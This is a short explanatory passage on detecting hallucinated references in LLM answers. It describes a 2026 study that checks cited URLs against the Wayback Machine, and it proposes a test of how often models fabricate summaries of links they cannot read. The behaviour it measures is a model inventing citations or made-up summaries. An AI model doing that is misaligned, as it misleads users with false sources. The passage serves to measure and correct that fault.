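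Researchers have automated a test for the opposite mistake, in which a model invents links to support its answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a program that requests every URL in a model's answer and looks for any that fail in the Wayback Machine. It classifies a failed link as stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if there is none. By this standard, the dead page that Schwartz found in Bard's citations was stale. The count of hallucinated links could be too low or too high in individual cases because the archive does not hold every real page, but the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

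A similar program could measure fabricated summaries by repeating Willison's test on a model without tools, in both free text and fixed formats. A few hundred invented links would give a useful estimate. If a model declined to summarize all of 300 varied links, its true fabrication rate for links of that kind would probably be below 1%, since a model that fabricated 1% of the time would decline all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300).
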